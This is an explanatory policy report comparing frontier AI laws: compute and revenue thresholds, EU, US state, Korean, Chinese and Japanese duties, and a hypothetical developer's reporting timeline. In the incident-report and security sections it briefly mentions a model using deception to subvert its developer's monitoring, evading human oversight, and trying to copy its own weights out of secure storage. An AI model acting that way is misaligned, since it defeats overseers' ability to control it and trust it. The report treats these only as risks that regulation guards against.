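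The three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's May 2026 tally were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to CSIS. The earlier list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The May tally has no Google or Anthropic model above 10^26, not even Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws led the White House that spring to consider government review before release. Missing data is a more likely explanation for its absence than a small training run.

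Forecasts are even less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from past investment and model releases. It counts only notable models with their own large training run, so it excludes later versions built on the same base. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers the lower threshold.

| Count or forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
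|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, to mid-2025 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 2 with a numerical estimate |
| Epoch AI's tally in May 2026, from CSIS | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2027 | – | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 103 to 306 | – |
| Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | – | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

Epoch AI had expected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but the public tally in May 2026 was three. Either developers trained fewer very large models than it expected or they disclosed less about them, and the public data are not enough to tell which. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above the EU threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The uncertainty in their forecast ran from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to help decide how many staff a regulator needs.

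Staffing is nevertheless their main reason for wanting a higher threshold. They recommend raising the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would give a small team of evaluators too many cases. The Commission has not followed this advice. Even if it did, the number of models above the new threshold would stay within a target of 10 to 20 only briefly. Epoch AI's central forecast is that the total above 10^26 will grow from about ten to about thirty within a year, although that total includes older models that a regulator might no longer need to examine.

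### Revenue and spending tests

A compute test on its own treats a start-up and a technology giant the same way. To address this, California also uses a $500 million revenue test, as does the bill pending in Massachusetts, according to CSIS.

In their advice to California, Bommasani and colleagues warned that ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees, could miss small firms with very capable models, giving DeepSeek as the example. They also warned that these measures could catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. California avoids the second problem, because a retailer with billions in sales is not a large frontier developer until it trains a frontier model. The first problem remains, because a laboratory with plenty of investment but no sales yet could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter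 duties.

A spending test is based on what the developer paid for compute. New York's original bill, like the vetoed SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. At exactly those figures, a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If chips become twice as cost-effective, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so as chips improve, developers can use more compute before they reach the spending threshold. Bommasani and colleagues also find cost hard to compare between developers. A company that owns its chips and one that rents them may record different costs for the same run.

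New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost at least $5 million. CSIS links this clause to the alarm in January 2025 over DeepSeek's R1, a strong model that reportedly cost only $6 million. Legislators later removed the clause, and CSIS thinks they probably realised that naming one technique would leave the law useless against newer techniques.

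Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, uses two spending tests instead of a compute threshold. The developer must have spent more than $5 million on compute for the model, and more than $100 million on compute for all its models over the previous twelve months. The bill includes the second test because the cost of a final training run leaves out the experiments behind it. At its reported cost of $6 million, DeepSeek's R1 would meet the first test. It would meet the second only if DeepSeek's total spending on compute was high enough. Outsiders cannot check that total, but CSIS believes it was much higher than the reported figure suggests. The bill was still at an early stage in June 2026, and CSIS thinks its coverage of cheaper models may not survive.

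### Reach, capability and designation

Training compute does not measure how many people use a model. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could affect society very differently if one is used only by a research group and the other by half of Europe. For this reason, some rules count users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

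User numbers have drawbacks as a test for frontier models. They become available too late to affect how the developer trained or tested the model, and they are zero for a model used only inside the company, although California's law addresses risks from internal use. Developers of downloadable models may not know how many users they have. Bommasani and colleagues think a regulator would need some other way to monitor the market before it could rely on user numbers.

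Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators worry about. A law could cover any model that scores above a set level on finding software vulnerabilities, whatever its training compute. This would include the small, specialised model that Newsom described in his veto message and exclude a large but mediocre one. The difficulty is agreeing on the tests. Bommasani and colleagues ask which evaluations anyone should trust, and suggest that government testing institutes and companies' own safety frameworks could in time supply a common standard. A capability score also doesn't exist before training, so rules on security during training would still need an earlier trigger.

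The EU combines all of these tests by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission may consider criteria including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the estimated cost, time or energy of training, benchmark results, and the model's reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold has missed.

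Designation is the best available way to cover small but dangerous models, because it does not require predicting which training technique will matter next. But it leaves developers uncertain, since they cannot work out in advance from a single number whether the Commission will choose their model. It also relies on officials noticing the model, and most of the evidence listed in Annex XIII appears only once people are using it. An early version of California's SB 53 included a weaker form of this power, under which the attorney general could propose covering smaller developers but only the legislature could add them. The final act left this provision out.

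### Regulating the company instead of the model

Revenue tests still apply only to companies with a covered model. A more radical proposal is to cover the company directly and apply the duties to everything it develops.

The main argument for regulating developers instead of individual models is that "a model" is becoming hard to define. Erben and colleagues describe developers that update a model continually, build many versions on one base, merge models and may soon train without a clear beginning or end. In each case, it can be unclear whether the result is a new model and how much compute to count toward it. A law that applies to the developer avoids these questions. It would also remove the incentive to stop training just below a threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations for example, and it would cover the small distilled models that a leading laboratory makes from its largest one. Several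 of the risks depend on how the company operates, including how it protects model weights and uses AI internally, which changes little when one model replaces another. The safety frameworks that the state laws require already apply to the whole company.

The objections to company-based rules are mostly about how to choose the companies. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were small by some conventional measures, and that a new entrant may be small by all of them. A pure company rule could miss such a newcomer, while a compute test would catch its first very large training run. A company rule could also be too broad, putting the same duties on a covered firm's harmless speech-recognition tool as on its best chatbot. A test tied to AI would work better than one based on general company size. Yearly spending on training compute, the second half of Michigan's test,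 is probably the best measure legislators have tried, although a regulator would need access to company accounts to use it.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a compute threshold with two other tests. It covers companies that develop AI or offer products built on it, but not their users. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the Act's safety duties for large-scale AI apply only if a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights. The EU, by contrast, presumes systemic risk from training compute alone.

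A company with such a system has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life, set up a risk-management system, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Two other groups of duties have nothing to do with scale:

- Providers of high-impact AI, which includes systems for recruitment and loan decisions, must check whether their product falls into this class and can ask the ministry to decide. If it does, they need plans for managing risk and explaining the system, protection for users and human supervision. They must post the main points publicly and keep the records for five years.
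- Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. For deepfakes the label has to be one that people can clearly recognise. For other content, a machine-readable watermark is enough.

Korea does use company size for one purpose. A foreign provider with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of more than a million Korean users a day over three months. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, adds that a company the ministry has fined for ignoring an order may also need one. The representative submits the safety results for large-scale AI on the company's behalf.

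The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government would issue fines only when a company ignored a corrective order. According to Shin & Kim, it can also fine companies for failing to give advance notice or appoint a representative. The difference has no practical effect yet, because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 or later. During that period it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human-rights violations. 심's *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Amazon's cloud business was still praising Korea for spending the Act's first year on guidance instead of punishment.

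The Korea Herald reported that when the Act took effect, the Korean government believed no model anywhere met the criteria for the large-scale safety duties. The compute threshold alone can hardly explain this, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than four times the threshold. That estimate is one of the better-documented ones. Either officials did not accept such estimates or they thought the other two conditions excluded every model. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that Korea's threshold, which is ten times the EU's, would catch very few models, and called the approach minimalist. The government presents this as deliberate restraint to help the industry grow.

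The Act has changed once since then, through amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), an article in a Korean business daily, lists among them a duty on public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and support for people who have difficulty using AI. The criteria for high-impact AI were still among the industry's concerns.

### China's test of public influence

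China's registration rule has no size threshold. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures exclude technology that is not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company has to register a small chatbot on a popular app but not a far larger model that it uses only in its own research.

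Bommasani and colleagues mainly advise choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. The Chinese test fits this advice because its purpose is to control what the public sees, and public access is a better measure of that than training compute. The test would be a poor way to find a model that could help a small group build a weapon.

### Changing the thresholds

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's central forecast assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would, about eighteen months later, be a tenth of the size of the new largest run and too low to single it out.

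It is harder to say whether a threshold should go up or down. Erben and colleagues explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same capability then takes less compute. Limited staff at the regulator and society's growing ability to defend itself against a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models, and they would rather use other rules to deal with the spread of older capabilities.

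The threshold could update automatically, staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 3 as the largest, it would have been 4.6 × 10^25 in mid-2025, and six models on Epoch AI's list had estimates above that. That is a manageable number of models, but developers could not plan around a moving threshold, and a leading company could shift it for competitors by choosing what to disclose. Reviews at fixed intervals are more predictable, though a review every six months would have to allow for compute roughly doubling before the next one. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would publish projected ranges to give developers some warning.

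Of the systems in force, the EU's is the closest to this. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act and designate individual models in the meantime. Korea's 10^26 figure is in the decree that implements its Act, so the government can revise it without a new law. China has no compute threshold.

The American states have the least flexible arrangement. California's review, due by 1 January 2027, can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. Three states now have the 10^26 threshold from Biden's 2023 order in their statutes, though the order is no longer in force. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that the threshold was meant to be temporary, until officials had consulted and settled on better technical conditions. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the threshold "an acceptable starting point" and acknowledged that some powerful models might not be covered.

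## What covered developers must do

A covered developer's duties depend on its tier. In the European Union, the tier depends on the model, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the upper tier as under review. In California, New York and Illinois, the tier depends on the company's revenue.

According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the three state laws each cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. A developer therefore cannot avoid these laws by moving to another state.

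| Duty | Every frontier developer (state laws) | Large frontier developers only (state laws) | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one (Illinois from 2028) | Write and follow one; send it to the AI Office |
| Report at release | Seven basic facts, published | Summaries of risk assessments, published | Full report to the AI Office |
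| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation (California, Illinois) | Anonymous internal channel (California, Illinois) | EU directive, with additions in the code |
| Risk from internal use | None | Summary about every three months | Part of the release report |
| Registration | None | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | Notify the Commission of each model |

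### The basic duties

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated text of that part of the AI Act, contains four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- Write technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The provider may protect its trade secrets.
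- Adopt a copyright policy, including a way to detect and respect rights holders who have reserved their works from text and data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

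Most of the American duties come from *California SB 53* (2025), which New York and Illinois copied closely. Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Catastrophic risk broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

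None of the seven facts is about danger, and a developer below the revenue threshold does not have to tell the public anything else at release. In all three acts, the civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not risk those penalties.

### The safety framework

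The framework that a large frontier developer must publish and follow has to address ten topics:

1. how it uses national, international and industry standards
2. the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
4. how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. its use of outside assessors
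6. when it updates the framework
7. how it protects unreleased model weights
8. how it responds to incidents
9. its internal governance
10. the risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around human oversight

California, Illinois and New York list the same topics but word the duty differently. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording gives officials a better basis for rejecting a description that states only general principles.

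The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It does not have to send the framework to any state office, although New York's office for frontier AI, in the Department of Financial Services, can require this by regulation. The developer may redact information in published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

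Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detail. Providers may sign the code as one way to show compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

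The code also requires a framework but is more specific about its contents. The developer must define tiers of risk, justify which ones it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which the state laws don't require. It must state whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead. The developer has to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

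The public sees less under the code, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In the United States, officials see the same redacted version as the public unless they go to court or, in New York, write a rule.

### Risk assessment before release

The state laws require a large developer to have a framework that covers testing and to comply with it, but they do not directly require testing before release. The amount of testing therefore depends on what the company has written in its framework. None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

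Under the EU code, the developer must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one with model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, as in the American laws, but it must justify them to a regulator that can see the evidence.

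### The report at release

A large frontier developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took under its framework. The report is due by the time the developer makes the model available to third parties. A system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that claims about a model are easier to check.

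Illinois's framework duty starts a year after most of the state's other duties (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). During 2027 a large developer must therefore summarise the assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. In practice it will use the framework it wrote for California.

The EU equivalent is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. It contains much more:

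- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities drawn out as fully as possible
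- the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything) and the topics on which the model should refuse
- how the developer expects to develop the model over the next six months

The code allows redactions in this report only where national security laws require them. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version without delay. A developer must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The public receives a summary on the same terms as for the framework.

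### Security of the model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The state laws address this only through the large developer's framework and set no minimum standard.

The EU code sets a security standard by describing the attackers a developer must defend against. At a minimum, these include a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million for the operation and substantial existing infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. The developer must also defend against insiders, including any AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of secure storage. It can replace the code's listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objectives if it justifies them in the Model Report.

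These duties last until the developer deletes the weights securely or publishes them. A model is exempt if a more capable one is publicly downloadable, since a thief could download that instead. The minimum level of security does not have to cover attacks by hostile states, but a developer has to consider other attackers it expects, given what its model can do.

### Incident reports

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical terms. It is any of these four events:

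- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (removal), that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

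Only the fourth event can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The definition also leaves out some very costly events. If a model acting on its own carried out a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and injured nobody, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised, because the damage was under $1 billion.

The EU code classifies incidents by the type of harm and gives less time for the more urgent types.

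| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
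| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

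The deadlines for reporting incidents start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which a company might place at the end of its investigation. Illinois's deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a slow internal inquiry doesn't extend it. New York uses either that moment or the company's formal determination. The EU code's deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

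A state report can be short, with the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description. The first report under the EU code also covers the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the developer's response. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

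Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state offices. Public-records laws in the three states do not give access to developers' reports. Instead, the offices publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Each state can also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then follow that rule instead.

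### Whistleblowers

California bars every frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

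Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send a monthly update on the investigation to whoever filed the report, and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

The main weakness is California's definition of a covered employee, which includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who comes across a cover-up while working on something else has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois deals with this better. Its engrossed bill has nearly the same rules for covered employees, and the act as signed also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

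New York's act has no whistleblower protections. Earlier drafts included them, but legislators left them out of the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU has a general whistleblower directive. Its code also lists good practices, such as telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year, but only as examples of a "healthy risk culture".

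### Risk from internal use

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before release, for example to write code or help train its successor. The three states do not require a release report until the model reaches third parties, so legislators separately required large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, while New York's office has to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and only officials who need the information may see them.

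The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. That developer would probably be breaking its own framework, though, which must explain how it assesses this risk. The EU code requires no quarterly summary, but its Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model internally, including to build or oversee other models.

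### A release and a break-in

Calder, a hypothetical Texas company that has signed the EU code, earned $700 million in 2026. On 4 January 2027 it begins training a model that will take 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and it notifies the European Commission the same day.

Calder becomes a large frontier developer under California's act as soon as training starts. The act gives no lead time, so Calder needs a published framework from that day. For the EU, it has until 1 February to finish a framework and until 8 February to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so Calder probably has no duties under it until release.

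Before Calder offers the model in New York and Illinois, it must file a disclosure statement in each state and pay a share of the regulator's costs. As a private company, it must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years.

Calder releases the model on 7 June. One document on its website can serve as the transparency report for all three states if the summaries are machine-readable. The Model Report is due in Brussels the same day, or by 28 June if the AI Office accepts an interim version. Calder must also have its copyright policy in place and publish its summary of training content.

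The Californian and EU rules come closest to a direct conflict over removing sensitive passages. If Calder considers a passage about biological tests dangerous for US national security, California allows it to remove the passage from its document there. Under the EU code, Calder would have to include the passage in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office unless a national security law required its removal. The AI Office would then have to keep the passage confidential.

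On 6 September Calder's security staff discover that intruders have copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, but under the EU code theft of weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, and Calder must report it by 11 September. It must also update its Model Report, because it accepted the model's risk on the assumption that the weights were secure.

In California, New York and Illinois, Calder does not have to file an incident report, because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. It could report voluntarily, and other laws, such as those on data breaches, may apply. It must not make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it can stay silent. If Calder had failed to follow the security practices in its framework, it would be in breach, though officials would have no obvious way to find out. A covered employee in California could tell the attorney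 general.

On 15 November Calder learns that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a hospital and that a patient was seriously injured. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, and the deadlines start:

| Rule | Report on the theft in September | Report on the injury in November |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | 11 September | 30 November, or 17 November if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital |
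| California | None | 30 November |
| New York | None | 18 November |
| Illinois | None | 18 November |

If the criminals seem about to attack another hospital, Calder must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A lawyer could still argue that the criminals, not the theft, caused the injury, because the state laws do not define "results in".

The gap is serious because a warning would have been most useful in the ten weeks between the theft and the attack, when authorities could have alerted hospitals and helped to trace the thieves. Few companies train models of this size, so a small office is unlikely to be flooded with minor reports, which legislators may have wanted to prevent. New York could fix the problem most easily because its office can add reporting requirements by regulation, while California and Illinois would probably have to change their statutes.

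### How far disclosure works as regulation

The state laws rest on the idea that publishing information changes how companies behave, even when they don't need official approval. Brookings, a Washington think tank, presents California's law as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology's development. California's legislature also expected disclosure to improve accountability, competition and public trust.

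When safety frameworks were voluntary, a company could publish a vague one or quietly drop a promise. Now that they are mandatory, a researcher can compare the frameworks of all the large developers and ask why one company's threshold for biological risk is higher than another's. A journalist can compare a transparency report with the company's framework, and a company that weakens a commitment has to explain the change publicly. The attorney general can sue over a false claim of compliance, which gives company lawyers a reason to read the safety documents before publication.

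Disclosure does much less to show whether the commitments are good enough. Suppose Calder tests how much its model helps novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure and finds that it raises their success rate by 35 percentage points. If the framework sets the danger threshold at 20 points, Calder has to apply its strongest safeguards, but if the threshold is 50, it can release the model without them. Either framework is lawful in all three states. The transparency report must summarise the result, but Calder could argue that "below our threshold" is a summary, which would not tell readers how close the model came.

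Calder could also change the threshold after seeing the result. It would have 30 days to publish the new framework, so customers might be using the model before anyone outside the company knew about the change. The risk of embarrassing news coverage could deter Calder, but the change would be legal.

The EU's approach is stronger on this point because the AI Office receives the evaluation results, the samples and the reasons for the threshold, and can ask why Calder chose 50. That only helps if the office has enough expert staff to read the reports closely. Outsiders see at most a summary, so they have to trust the office. The American approach lets more people look for problems, but with much weaker evidence than the AI Office has. A company that operates in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules, so each approach makes up for some of the other's weakness.

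Some information does not become public under either. The three states do not require a published release report for a model that a company uses only internally, and the annual accounts of incidents will be anonymous. If California's first account lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing went wrong, developers failed to notice a problem, or thefts like Calder's fell outside the definition. From 2028 Illinois will give one outsider, the independent auditor, access to the unredacted documents. The auditor will check that a developer has complied with the act, but the act would not stop Calder from setting its threshold at 50.

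## Co-regulation in Japan: the state sets the duties and industry writes the standards

Calder, the hypothetical company in the last section, could lawfully set its own danger threshold for biological risk because it wrote its own safety framework. A legislature could set the threshold by statute instead, but it would have to know the right number and amend the law whenever the tests changed. Under co-regulation, an industry body would work out the number and a regulator would supervise.

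Japan considered this approach in early 2024, when a group working with the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published a draft law for the largest developers. Parliament passed a much lighter law without penalties in 2025, and the government now plans to add some.

### The case for letting industry write the standards

The literature on regulation describes two related arrangements. Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, and officials approve them and punish breaches. Under management-based regulation, the law requires a company to identify its risks, plan for them and keep records, but lets it choose the measures. For example, food-safety law often requires manufacturers to find the points where their food could become contaminated and show how they control them. California's framework duty is management-based. It would be closer to enforced self-regulation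 if an official had to approve each framework.

The Japanese draft also allowed an industry association to write one standard for everybody. According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, the standard would set details such as the level of cybersecurity and the scale and frequency of red-team tests.

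If a law requires outside red-team tests for the riskiest uses, someone has to decide how many testers to hire, how often to repeat the tests, and whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Those decisions depend on what the model can do and how earlier versions failed, and developers know far more about both than officials do.

Standards also have to change faster than statutes. The government AI Policy Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report that led to Japan's present law, explains that a law restricting people's rights has to state clearly what it covers, which takes time to work out, whereas officials can revise a guideline quickly as technology changes. Two years after the 2024 draft appeared, the LDP's main worry was agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, including cyberattacks. By then, a statute that prescribed tests of a chatbot's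 answers would have needed amending, while a general duty to test models in high-risk areas would have needed only a new industry standard.

### Where it can go wrong

A company that helps write a standard pays to comply with every strict clause in it, while the harm from a weak clause may fall on other people. How much this matters depends on the duty. Developers lose money when someone steals a model's weights, so they have good reason to agree on a serious security standard. They lose much less if their model gives someone a little help with a pathogen and nobody traces it back to them.

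A regulator that relies on companies for information may come to see things their way, which scholars call capture. Industry had plenty of access to the Japanese process. Five of the study group's 14 members came from companies or business associations, and one came from a consumer organisation. Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the 15 witnesses. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* criticised the group's discussions as closed and recommended an open process with a wider range of participants. However, this access does not prove capture, and officials need to consult developers to learn how they work.

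CSIS notes that start-ups often lack the resources for safety and governance work, so they are unlikely to send people to a standards committee. Large companies may then write standards that are hard to meet without a large compliance department. The 2024 draft reduced this problem by not covering start-ups, but one that grew large enough to be covered would have to follow rules its bigger competitors had written.

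The hardest objection to answer is that officials may be unable to judge the reports they receive. In December 2025 an LDP subcommittee called for drastically strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, the government body that evaluates AI models. The LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) calls for an institute that developers around the world would commission to test frontier models before release. The institute would have to rely on other organisations while it built up its own expertise. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 was 502.7 billion yen, of which 455.9 billion was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI and 1.1 billion, about 0.2%, was for AI governance.

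Co-regulation therefore depends on the state having the power to demand the evidence behind a report, staff who can understand that evidence, and a way to overrule an industry standard that is too low. A state with all three can probably get better standards from industry than officials would write alone, especially on subjects such as security, where a failure also harms the developer. The critics are right if the state lacks them, because a compulsory report then contains only what the company chooses to put in it. They are most clearly right about risks that fall on outsiders and are hard to observe, such as misuse in biology.

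### The draft law of February 2024

Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024), four lawyers and a law professor, drafted the "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI" for an LDP project team on AI. The draft was a private proposal, set out in slides, that left many points undecided.

The group worried that Japan would lack information. In one of its scenarios, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for advanced AI, offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American company's model. The company gives the American and European authorities a detailed account first, because their laws require it, and Japan finds out later and in less detail.

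The law would have worked in six steps. First, the state would designate the developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose. Second, each designated developer would have to set up arrangements for seven things:

1. testing by its own staff and by outsiders, such as red-team tests, for AI in especially high-risk areas
2. sharing information about risks with other companies and the government
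3. investing in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights
4. detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties
5. a way to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI
6. publishing what its AI can and cannot do
7. promoting research on the risks of AI to society

These are adapted from pledges that American companies made to the White House in 2023, but they omit an eighth pledge, about using AI to solve society's problems.

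In the third step, individual companies or industry associations would write and publish standards specifying what these duties require. The authors compared this with the EU's product rules, where the law sets general requirements and private standards bodies fill in the details. They also cited a Japanese precedent, a law on large digital platforms that the economy ministry administers in a similar way.

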